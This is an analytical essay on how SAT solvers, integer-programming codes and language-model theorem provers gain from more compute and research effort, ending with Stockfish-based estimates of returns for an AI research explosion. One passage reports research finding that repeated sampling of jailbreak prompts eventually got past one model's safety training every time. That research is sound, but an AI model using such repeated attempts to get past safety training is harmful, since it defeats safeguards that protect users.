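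Old benchmark sets tend to become too easy. Fichte and colleagues ran Glucose, a 2016 solver, on 241 instances from a 1992–93 challenge. It solved 225, nearly all in under a second. Developers also tune their solvers on published instances, so a new solver may do better on an old set than on problems its developers have never seen.

The average speed-up between two solvers depends on how the tester treats instances that the old solver never finishes. Suppose the old solver takes 100 seconds on one instance and 1,000 on another, and would need a year for a third. The new solver takes 10, 10 and 1 seconds. The geometric mean speed-up is 32 if the tester leaves out the third instance, and 153 if the tester stops the old solver after an hour and counts that hour as its time. The true figure is about 3,160.

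This bias affects a widely used figure from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). The paper reports that releases of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on 1,892 integer programs, with hardware held fixed. It calls the estimate conservative because older releases probably hit the time limit more often.

### Old solvers on new computers, and the reverse

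Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested old and new SAT solvers on old and new hardware, as Christiano had proposed for chess engines. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on both a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and a 2019 machine with a Xeon processor running at up to 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per instance.

Recent competition instances were often too big for the old computer, so the researchers used a set of 200 from competitions in 2009 and 2012. The source code of one old solver, siege, seems to be lost, but its binary still ran.

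| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Average of the old solvers | | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| Average of the new solvers | | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer beat old solvers on the new computer by 94 to 80. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware.

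The evidence that software mattered more is weak. If we treat each group of three as a random sample of its generation, the 14-instance difference has a standard error of about 11. The two combinations tie at 124 if we count the instances that at least one solver in a group finished. The instances may also favour the new solvers, because developers had widely used this set for tuning, and the old solvers came out before it existed.

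The interaction between software and hardware is much clearer. Replacing only the computer adds 27 solved instances on average, and replacing only the solvers adds 41, but replacing both adds 138. Some of the extra gain could arise because the set has many instances of medium difficulty. To allow for that, suppose a new computer and a new solver each multiply the odds of solving an instance by a fixed factor. The new solvers on the new computer should then have solved about 62% of the set, but they solved 95.5%.

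MapleSat19 shows most clearly how solver and hardware interact. It won the 2019 solver competition and came first on the new computer in this study, but it was the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they suspect its data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware. Grasp solved only three more instances on hardware twenty years newer. A measured return to compute is therefore specific to the solver and the set of instances tested.

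### Linear and integer programs since 1947

The record for linear programming is longer. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) begins with George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947. One early application, a diet problem with 77 variables, took 120 man-days to solve by hand. By 1953 a similar problem took about eight hours on a machine, much of it spent feeding in cards manually. The first commercial code to use branch and bound for integer programs came in the mid-1960s, and the UK National Coal Board used it to choose which mines to close.

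From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made one leading linear-programming code about 3,300 times as fast, and better machines contributed another factor of 1,600. Yet by the 1980s, after nearly 40 years of work, many people thought such codes had matured and that the simplex algorithm would not get much faster. Integer-programming codes had also remained largely unchanged from the 1970s until the late 1990s. A long period with little progress was therefore poor evidence that little improvement was left.

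*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a cumulative speed-up of 780,000 times in solving integer programs between 1991 and 2015 from software alone. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) gives far smaller estimates.

| Problems | Period | Gain from software | Gain from hardware | Software doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1988–2004 | 3,300 times | 1,600 times | 16 months |
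| Integer | 1991–2015 | 780,000 times | 570,000 times (from 1993) | 15 months |
| Linear | 2001–2020 | 9 times | 20 times | 6 years |
| Integer | 2001–2020 | 50 times | 20 times | 3.4 years |

A slowdown in progress may explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the two integer-programming periods overlap. If the 780,000-fold gain had accumulated steadily, the gain from 2001 to 2015 would have been about 2,700-fold, compared with 50-fold over the longer period that Koch and colleagues studied.

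Part of the gap comes from the choice of baseline. According to ZIB, the Berlin institute where Koch works, the paper compared the best solvers of 2020 with a "virtual best" solver of 2001, which takes the fastest old result on each instance. This makes the 2001 solvers look stronger than any one of them was.

Koch and colleagues write that their speed-up factors vary greatly between instances and considerably underestimate algorithmic progress, because modern solvers finish within seconds many instances that the old codes could not solve in any reasonable time. A company with such a problem gains a solution it could not get before, which an average speed-up doesn't measure.

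The hardware estimates differ even more than the software ones. The factor of 570,000 describes hardware speed in general, whereas the factor of 20 describes how much faster computers became at solving these particular problems. One reason for the gap, according to Bixby, is that recent processors have gained most of their power from additional cores, and attempts to spread the simplex algorithm across cores have had essentially no success.

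Newcomers have caught up quickly. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists several Chinese solvers released since 2019, including COPT and Alibaba's MindOpt, and reports that some are already among the top performers in Hans Mittelmann's public benchmarks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes solver progress to decades of small improvements in branching, cutting planes, presolving and other parts of the solver.

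### What a speed-up adds to problem size

Suppose a solver's running time is proportional to b^n, where n is the number of variables and b is the factor by which each extra variable multiplies the work. If the solver becomes S times faster, the largest problem it can finish in the same time grows by

log S / log b variables.

Koch and colleagues estimate that hardware and software together have made solving integer programs about 1,000 times faster. If a solver had to try every combination of true and false, its running time would double with each added variable (b = 2), so this speed-up would let it handle only about ten more variables in the same time, such as 60 instead of 50.

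| Running time | Variables added by a speed-up of 1,000 | Variables added by a speed-up of 5.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 10 | 22 |
| 1.307^n | 26 | 58 |

The base 1.307 comes from the best worst-case bound on running time proven before October 2026 for 3-SAT, in which each clause has at most three variables. The factor of 5.3 million is Bixby's combined gain for linear programming, used here only as an example of a very large speed-up. It would add only 58 variables to the hardest 3-SAT problems solvable in a given time. Measured by problem size, returns to speed are logarithmic because each doubling of speed adds the same number of variables.

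If running time instead grows as a power of n, such as n³, a speed-up of 1,000 lets a solver handle problems ten times as large. Some algorithms for linear programs have running times that grow this way, so faster solvers can handle much larger linear programs.

Real SAT and integer-programming instances often avoid the exponential limit too. According to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers were routinely solving practical integer programs with thousands of variables by the end of the 1990s. In *SAT solving using conflict-driven clause learning and its application to classical planning*, Vanhove (2024) attributes similar success in SAT to structure in industrial instances. For example, a formula describing a circuit may have thousands of variables, but propagation can determine the rest once the solver has fixed the inputs, so the number of variables is a poor measure of the formula's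 difficulty.

A better algorithm can also change how quickly running time grows with problem size. If a new method reduces the running time from 2^n to 2^(n/2), the largest problem solvable in a given time doubles in size. The speed-up is about a thousand times at 20 variables, a million times at 40 and a trillion times at 80. No single factor describes an improvement that depends on problem size, which may be one reason measured speed-ups vary so much between instances.

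### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c greater than zero. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms can only lower the base b of the worst-case running time b^n, and b cannot get arbitrarily close to 1.

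AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million output tokens. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Simpler proofs soon followed. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, who used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas were their own.

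The new algorithms count all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in time

2^(K n log log n / √(log n)),

where K is a constant. The factor multiplying n in the exponent eventually falls below any fixed number, so the running time eventually beats b^n for every b greater than 1. Theorists had spent the previous two decades improving the base 1.307 only in about the fourth decimal place.

The refutation removes the basis for many other results. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding k people in a group of n who all know each other. The hypothesis implied that checking every set of k people was essentially the best possible method. That may still be true, but theorists now need another argument for it.

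Many of these results still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a 1990 assumption called the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is equivalent to assuming that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because their exponent shrinks too slowly relative to n. Brunner and colleagues show that the usual proofs of difficulty still work under this assumption, with an arbitrarily small loss in the power of n.

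*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions Vertex Cover among the other problems that now have faster algorithms. Vertex Cover asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. The paper finds no such gain for several problems whose solution must be connected, because a natural translation into SAT needs about n log n variables, and the extra variables cancel the saving. Fortnow adds that the best algorithm for the Travelling Salesman problem still takes roughly 2^n time.

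### Why practical solvers gain nothing yet

The improvement begins only at sizes no computer could store. With base-2 logarithms and K assumed to be 1, the factor multiplying n is still 0.97 for a formula with a million variables. The old guarantee of 1.307^n corresponds to a factor of 0.386. The new factor would fall below that only at around 2^560 variables, whereas the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms.

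The real constants are much worse. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the time-leap experiment, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates the formula size at which the algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones. The original version would do so at about 2^33,858 clauses when counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. Working with Claude models, Majdoddin reduced this to about 2^420 within days of the announcement. For general 3-SAT, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables. Despite its theoretical importance, the algorithm therefore adds no solved instances and no speed-up on any benchmark that a SAT competition could run.

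Linear programming offers a precedent for a practical method following an impractical proof. Bixby recounts that Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs in 1979, but that people quickly stopped using it for actual computation. Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar found a polynomial-time method that also worked in practice, and its descendants are now often the fastest way to solve large linear programs from scratch.

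SAT may be harder to improve in this way. Majdoddin proved, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants. The proof doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm, but Majdoddin estimates that even with plausible improvements it would need about 2^370,000 clauses. A usable version would therefore require a new idea, not just more tuning of existing algorithms.

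## Measuring what theorem provers gain from more search

A theorem prover searches for a proof of a mathematical statement. Most current provers use language models, and in little more than two years they have gone from school competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis. Experimenters can measure the returns to search as they do for SAT solvers, by giving the same program more compute on the same problems. But a prover can use extra compute in several ways, and developers report their compute budgets in units that are hard to compare.

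### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose we want to prove in Lean that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Lean displays this statement as a goal, and the prover works on it with tactics, small programs that each carry out a step of the proof. The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true. The second splits the remaining goal into two, Q and P, and the third proves both from the assumption. Lean turns these steps into a complete proof, which its core program, the kernel, checks. Longer proofs also use theorems from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics.

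A reliable checker becomes more important as the search gets larger. Suppose a model writes a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, and a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of the incorrect ones. Then 10,000 attempts yield about one correct proof and 100 incorrect ones that pass review. Lean would reject all 100, so developers can run as many attempts as their computing budget allows without reading the failures.

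Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect of more attempts without a checker. They had a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, attempt 128 mathematical word problems up to 10,000 times each. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But choosing one answer, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, captured little of this gain. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

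Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement means what its writer intended. If the writer leaves out a condition, a prover may find a valid proof of the wrong theorem, and a larger search will find such a proof sooner.

### Ways to spend compute

The simplest method is to write a whole proof, check it, and start from scratch if it fails. These independent attempts are easy to run in parallel, but none of them builds on earlier ones.

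Tree search keeps partial progress on a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that adapts AlphaZero to Lean. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. When a tactic splits a goal into parts, the program must prove every part, much as a chess program needs an answer to each of its opponent's replies. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) had already combined tree search with feedback from Lean.

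A prover can also read Lean's error messages and revise a failed proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that ByteDance's system proved the second problem of the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school pupils, with revision at its lightest setting. Without revision, the system needed a budget of 8,192 independent attempts.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas, or intermediate results, can save far more. Suppose a proof needs two lemmas, and the model has a 1% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. If it has to prove both in the same attempt, it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average. If it works on them separately and keeps what it proves, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total. The saving depends on finding a useful split. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) describes a system that splits a theorem only after a direct proof fails. At its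 heaviest setting, Seed-Prover builds a pool of conjectures, tries to prove or disprove each one, and uses hundreds of the best resulting lemmas in the main proof.

AlphaProof's most compute-intensive method is to continue training for the specific problem it is trying to prove. It generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and learns from trying to prove them. Chess engines have no common equivalent, since a player can't spend days practising for one position in the middle of a game.

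### The chance of success in k attempts

Independent attempts are the easiest method to analyse. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Doubling the number of attempts squares the chance of failure, so two doublings reduce a 50% chance to 25% and then to about 6%. An easy problem, with a 0.1 chance of success per attempt, takes seven attempts to reach an even chance of being solved, while a hard one, with a 0.0001 chance, takes about 6,900.

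For a set of problems, pass@k is the average over the set, or the expected share that at least one of k attempts solves. Testers usually run more than k attempts and estimate it from the successes. If c of N attempts at a problem succeed, Brown and colleagues use

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, this gives 19.1% for pass@10. Putting p = 0.02 into the first formula gives 18.3%, which is too low on average.

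The table shows the effect of differences in difficulty between problems. The fourth column is for a test set with equal numbers of the two kinds of problem. The last column is for a test set with four equal groups of problems, with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.0001 | Half of each | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% | 32.6% | 18.9% |
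| 100 | 100% | 1.0% | 50.5% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 9.5% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 81.6% | 90.8% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With two kinds of problem, the score climbs quickly and then almost stalls once the model has solved the easy half. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts adds another 27 points, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 might wrongly conclude that more attempts would barely help. With four groups, each tenfold increase between 10 and 10,000 attempts brings another group within reach and raises the score by 23 to 25 points. Returns are therefore logarithmic for the set as a whole, although they are not for any individual problem.

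### A power law from the hardest problems

Brown and colleagues found that many measured curves roughly fit

log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^b,

where a and b are negative constants. As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and pass@k approaches 100%. The closer b is to zero, the more slowly this happens. The formula fitted least well on miniF2F-MATH, their set of problems stated in Lean, so it is only a rough guide for theorem provers.

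Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain where the power law comes from. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^β when x is small, the unsolved share is proportional to k^(−β), so b = −β. They prove that the power law appears at large k only if the hardest problems have roughly this distribution. They also tested older language models on mathematics problems and newer ones on prompts designed to get past their safety training. On each problem or prompt, the chance of failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the single-problem formula predicts. Every prompt got past one model's safety training within the allowed number of attempts, and that model's curve did not follow a power law because no hard cases were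 left.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) derives a similar power law from a model based on memorisation, so a good fit alone doesn't establish the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues have stronger evidence for their explanation because they measured the spread in difficulty directly and used it to predict the exponent.

### More attempts or a better model

The longest series of results is for miniF2F, a benchmark with a test set of 244 competition problems. Early systems solved 37% to 43% of them even with their largest budgets. The later provers below made independent attempts.

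| Prover | Date | Score at 32 attempts | Score with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 50.0% | 54.9% at 3,200 |
| Goedel-Prover | February 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% at 3,200; 64.7% at 25,600 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | – | 88.9% at 8,192 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 88.1% | 92.2% at 8,192 |
| Pythagoras-Prover | June 2026 | – | 93.0% at 2,048 |

The first two rows come from *Goedel-Prover* (2025). Going from 32 to 3,200 attempts added 4.9 points for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and 5.1 for Goedel-Prover, or less than a point per doubling. Their curves are nearly parallel, and Brown and colleagues also found similar slopes but different starting points among related models. When curves are parallel, switching to a better model has the same effect as multiplying the number of attempts by some factor. Here that factor is more than 1,000, because DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5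 would have needed about 40,000 attempts to match Goedel-Prover's score with 32 if it had continued at its measured slope.

Goedel-Prover's three data points allow a rough check of the power law. The exponent b is about −0.036 between the first two points and −0.034 between the last two. At that rate, raising its score from 57.6% to 76% would take about 400 million times as many attempts, or 13 billion per problem. The model might never reach 76%, because an exponent this close to zero may mean that it has no chance of solving some of the problems. Six months later, *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) reported 88.1% with 32 attempts.

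Both kinds of gain also appear in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), whose training pairs a general-purpose model with a small specialised prover to work on subgoals. The newer Goedel-Prover-V2 scored almost the same with 32 attempts as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with 8,192. Because Goedel-Prover-V2 is also smaller, the saving in attempts probably understates the saving in compute. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) improved on Goedel-Prover-V2's best score by only two problems, though it used a quarter of the attempts.

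Each doubling of attempts raised Goedel-Prover-V2's pass rate by only about half a percentage point, compared with 0.7 for the original. But V2 had fewer problems left to solve, and each doubling removed about 5% of its remaining failures, against 2% for the original. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a pass rate has an upper limit while the number of nines in it does not. Measured in nines, V2 gained more from search than the original, even though its pass rate rose less.

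Any compute that a better model saves on search has to be weighed against the compute used to train it. AlphaProof's main training used about 80,000 TPU-days (days of computation on one of Google's AI processors). Its largest search budget is 500 TPU-days per problem, so 160 problems at that budget would use as much compute as the main training. Like the Hex players, AlphaProof needed less search as its training progressed. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations, a rate that earlier versions could not reach even with far more simulations.

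### AlphaProof from two minutes to 500 days

AlphaProof has the widest range of published budgets. The IMO column covers past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam column covers problems from a North American undergraduate competition.

| Compute per problem | Method | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Tree search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | Tree search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
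| 50 TPU-days | Training on the problem | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on the problem | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Compute rises by a factor of 360,000, or 18.5 doublings, from the first row to the last. On the IMO problems, the gain was between 1.2 and 1.5 points per doubling at every step, which is close to logarithmic returns over an unusually wide range. On the Putnam problems, the gain was 1.4 points per doubling, then 0.9, then 3.2.

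The steady IMO figures combine two methods, because AlphaProof switched from tree search to further training between the second and third rows. Hubert and colleagues introduced this training for problems that extensive search had failed to solve. With tree search alone, the figures might have flattened, as the curves of individual chess engines did.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Hubert and colleagues report in their supplementary tables that the full increase in compute raised the IMO score from 39% to 76% in number theory but only from 11% to 20% in combinatorics. A test with more combinatorics would therefore have produced a flatter curve from the same program.

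At the 2024 IMO, an earlier version solved three of the five problems outside geometry after two to three days of further training on each. The two it failed to solve were both in combinatorics. A separate program solved the geometry problem, and the combined system scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

### Benchmarks with little left to solve

PutnamBench, a larger collection of Putnam problems, went from almost impossible to almost solved in about a year. In early 2025, Goedel-Prover solved 7 of its 644 problems with 512 attempts each. The set later grew to 672 problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 22 with 32 attempts and 47 with 1,024. Goedel-Prover-V2, which revised its proofs, solved 57 with 32 attempts and 86 with 184. For both provers, each doubling of attempts therefore increased the number of solved problems by 16% to 18% on average. When provers solve only a small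 share of the problems, as here, each doubling adds more solved problems than the one before.

By January 2026, a prover called Aleph had solved all but four of the problems. The leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) lists Aleph's results at three spending limits.

| Limit per problem | Solved | Unsolved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 500 | 172 | $23 |
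| $400 | 637 | 35 | $54 |
| $1,400 | 668 | 4 | $68 |

The prover solved another 137 problems when the limit rose from $100 to $400, but only 31 more when it rose to $1,400. Yet failures fell by a factor of 5 in the first step and almost 9 in the second. If the prover itself didn't change between entries, the gain in solved problems shrank only because there were fewer problems left to solve, a measurement problem that draws also cause in chess.

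The reported average cost of $23 probably leaves out the failures, or else the prover gave up on many of them early. If all 172 failures at the lowest limit had used their full $100, they alone would have brought the average over all 672 problems to about $26. Comparing provers by cost requires knowing which explanation is correct.

Better systems have also reduced the compute required. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), the new version solved 87.9% of PutnamBench using 10 days on an Nvidia H20 processor per problem, while its predecessor solved 50.4% using 18 days per problem. The improvement can't have come from more test-time compute, since the new version used less.

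In June 2026, *Goedel-Architect* reported solving all 244 miniF2F test problems. The system proved 242 at pass@1, and the last two took additional samples and guidance from natural-language proofs. It also solved 75.6% of PutnamBench at pass@1, more than the 70.0% that the system Hilbert had reached at pass@1840. But a single attempt by a system that plans, writes lemmas and revises them may involve many calls to a model and to Lean, so "pass@1" no longer describes a fixed amount of work. Developers should also report tokens, processor time or cost.

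MiniF2F can no longer show whether the best provers are improving, and PutnamBench has almost reached that point. Both can still show whether a prover needs less compute to get the same score.

### Open problems without a scoreboard

Open problems don't have this limit because there is no fixed list to complete. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully stated in Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on the problem.

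OpenAI followed in October with results on 372 open problems. Its model had attempted about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it produced results for roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Full solutions therefore covered about 6% of the problems attempted. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

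Each of these results took, on average, compute equivalent to three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues convert this to very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The average covers only attempts that produced a result, and most didn't. If failed attempts used as much compute on average, the whole project took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours and about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. The average is also a poor guide to one of the most important proofs, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a region where mathematicians had been unable to. OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours.

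### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

*Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude* (Voss, 2026) mentions that Anthropic also produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n for any whole number n greater than 2. According to the company's own account, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026), dozens of agents under one researcher did the work in 11 days. These figures don't show how much compute the proof took, because agents can run at very different speeds and for different lengths of time.

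Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents had an existing proof to follow. Their result is much stronger evidence about translating and completing a long argument in Lean than about how much search a prover needs to discover one.

The Riemann hypothesis, which had no known proof, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that the release consisted of Lean code and a four-page note, with no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the code runs to about 17 million lines and that written versions of the argument were longer than 250,000 pages.

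The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof the next day. They checked whether the code compiled, whether it proved the intended statement and whether it relied on a bug in the kernel. The statement was already in Mathlib before the proof, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the argument.

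Torres cites a report that contrasts Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used. The proof's length doesn't indicate the compute involved, because the proof leaves out every line of argument that failed. Anthropic did report a token count for its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

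### Why solved problems do not make a curve

Trends plotted from these results by date or difficulty can mislead if failed attempts go unreported. Suppose one laboratory solves 10 of 50 open problems and another solves 10 of 500. If both publish only their successes, their records look the same, although the first had ten times the success rate. OpenAI's count of about 4,000 attempted problems is valuable because it allows a success rate to be calculated. But a rate at one search budget doesn't show how success changes with more search, and it depends on the choice of problems. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, which an easier set of problems could explain.

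Results can also be selected from several attempts at a single problem. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* explains that some of the company's entries to First Proof, a test of AI on mathematical research problems, were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. Staff also sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. Such a result is closer to pass@k with an expert as the checker than to pass@1, so readers need to know k, the number of attempts, to interpret it.

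The charge that AI developers picked an easy target is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis than for earlier famous problems. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that it was reasonable to raise this concern about those problems, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. I think he is right, which makes the proof strong evidence of what AI can now do with expert guidance. It still doesn't show what twice the compute would have achieved, or whether half would have been enough.

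To measure that, a laboratory would have to fix a list of open problems in advance, run the same model on all of them at several budgets and publish every failure. Repeating the experiment with a later model would be harder, because that model may have learned published solutions in training, and the problems still unsolved are more difficult on average. A later model could then solve a smaller share of the remaining problems even if it were much better at mathematics.

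## Converting the records into returns to research effort

The records of engines and solvers show how much the software improved, but not how much work the improvements took. A forecast of AI systems doing AI research requires both. If software has kept improving only because more and more people worked on it, progress will slow once the amount of research stops growing. The returns parameter r relates software improvement to research effort, and its best-documented estimate for software comes from Stockfish.

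### The law of idea production

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to model productivity growth:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) E^λ.

A is the efficiency of the software, so the left side is its growth rate. E is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, efficiency grows half as fast for the same effort once software is four times as efficient. The exponent λ describes how well people work in parallel. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

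The returns parameter is r = λ/β. If effort grows at a steady rate g_E, the growth of efficiency eventually settles at a rate g_A where the two effects balance:

λ g_E = β g_A, so r = g_A / g_E.

With r = 0.83, for example, effort that doubles every five years would eventually make efficiency double every six.

### When software alone accelerates

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. If the AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, E = cA, and the law becomes

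(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, which means r is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, a factor below 1. If the first doubling takes time T, infinitely many doublings take

T / (1 − 2^(β−λ)),

which is a finite time. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, efficiency keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

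Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with artificial researchers who each write one paper a month. In both cases below, the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers and later doublings take more.

| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed if r = 0.63 | Months | Papers needed if r = 1.71 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
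| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. On the right, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding them, and the equation reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits first, so r has to fall below 1 at some point.

How fast the doubling time changes depends on λ and β separately. With r = 0.83, each doubling takes 16% longer than the last if λ is 1, but only 6% longer with the values of λ and β estimated for Stockfish. An r slightly below 1 can therefore mean a slowdown that would be hard to notice for years.

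### The Stockfish estimate, step by step

Erdil and colleagues needed a series for efficiency and a series for effort. The Stockfish project publishes both, which is rare.

They started with the Elo gain that the project measured for successive versions between 2013 and 2024, which gave them 255 usable data points. They then converted each gain into the extra compute that would have had the same effect, using

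efficiency gain = exp(Elo gain / 142.987).

The constant comes from the project's own tests of how extra time affects playing strength. It implies that doubling the compute adds 142.987 × ln 2, or about 99 Elo points.

They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the system Stockfish's developers use to try out proposed changes. A major contributor to the project had recommended this measure.

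Finally, they looked for the values of β and λ that made the observed history most likely. They allowed for random jumps in efficiency because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when it adopted a neural network. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeated the fit on 100 simulated samples.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

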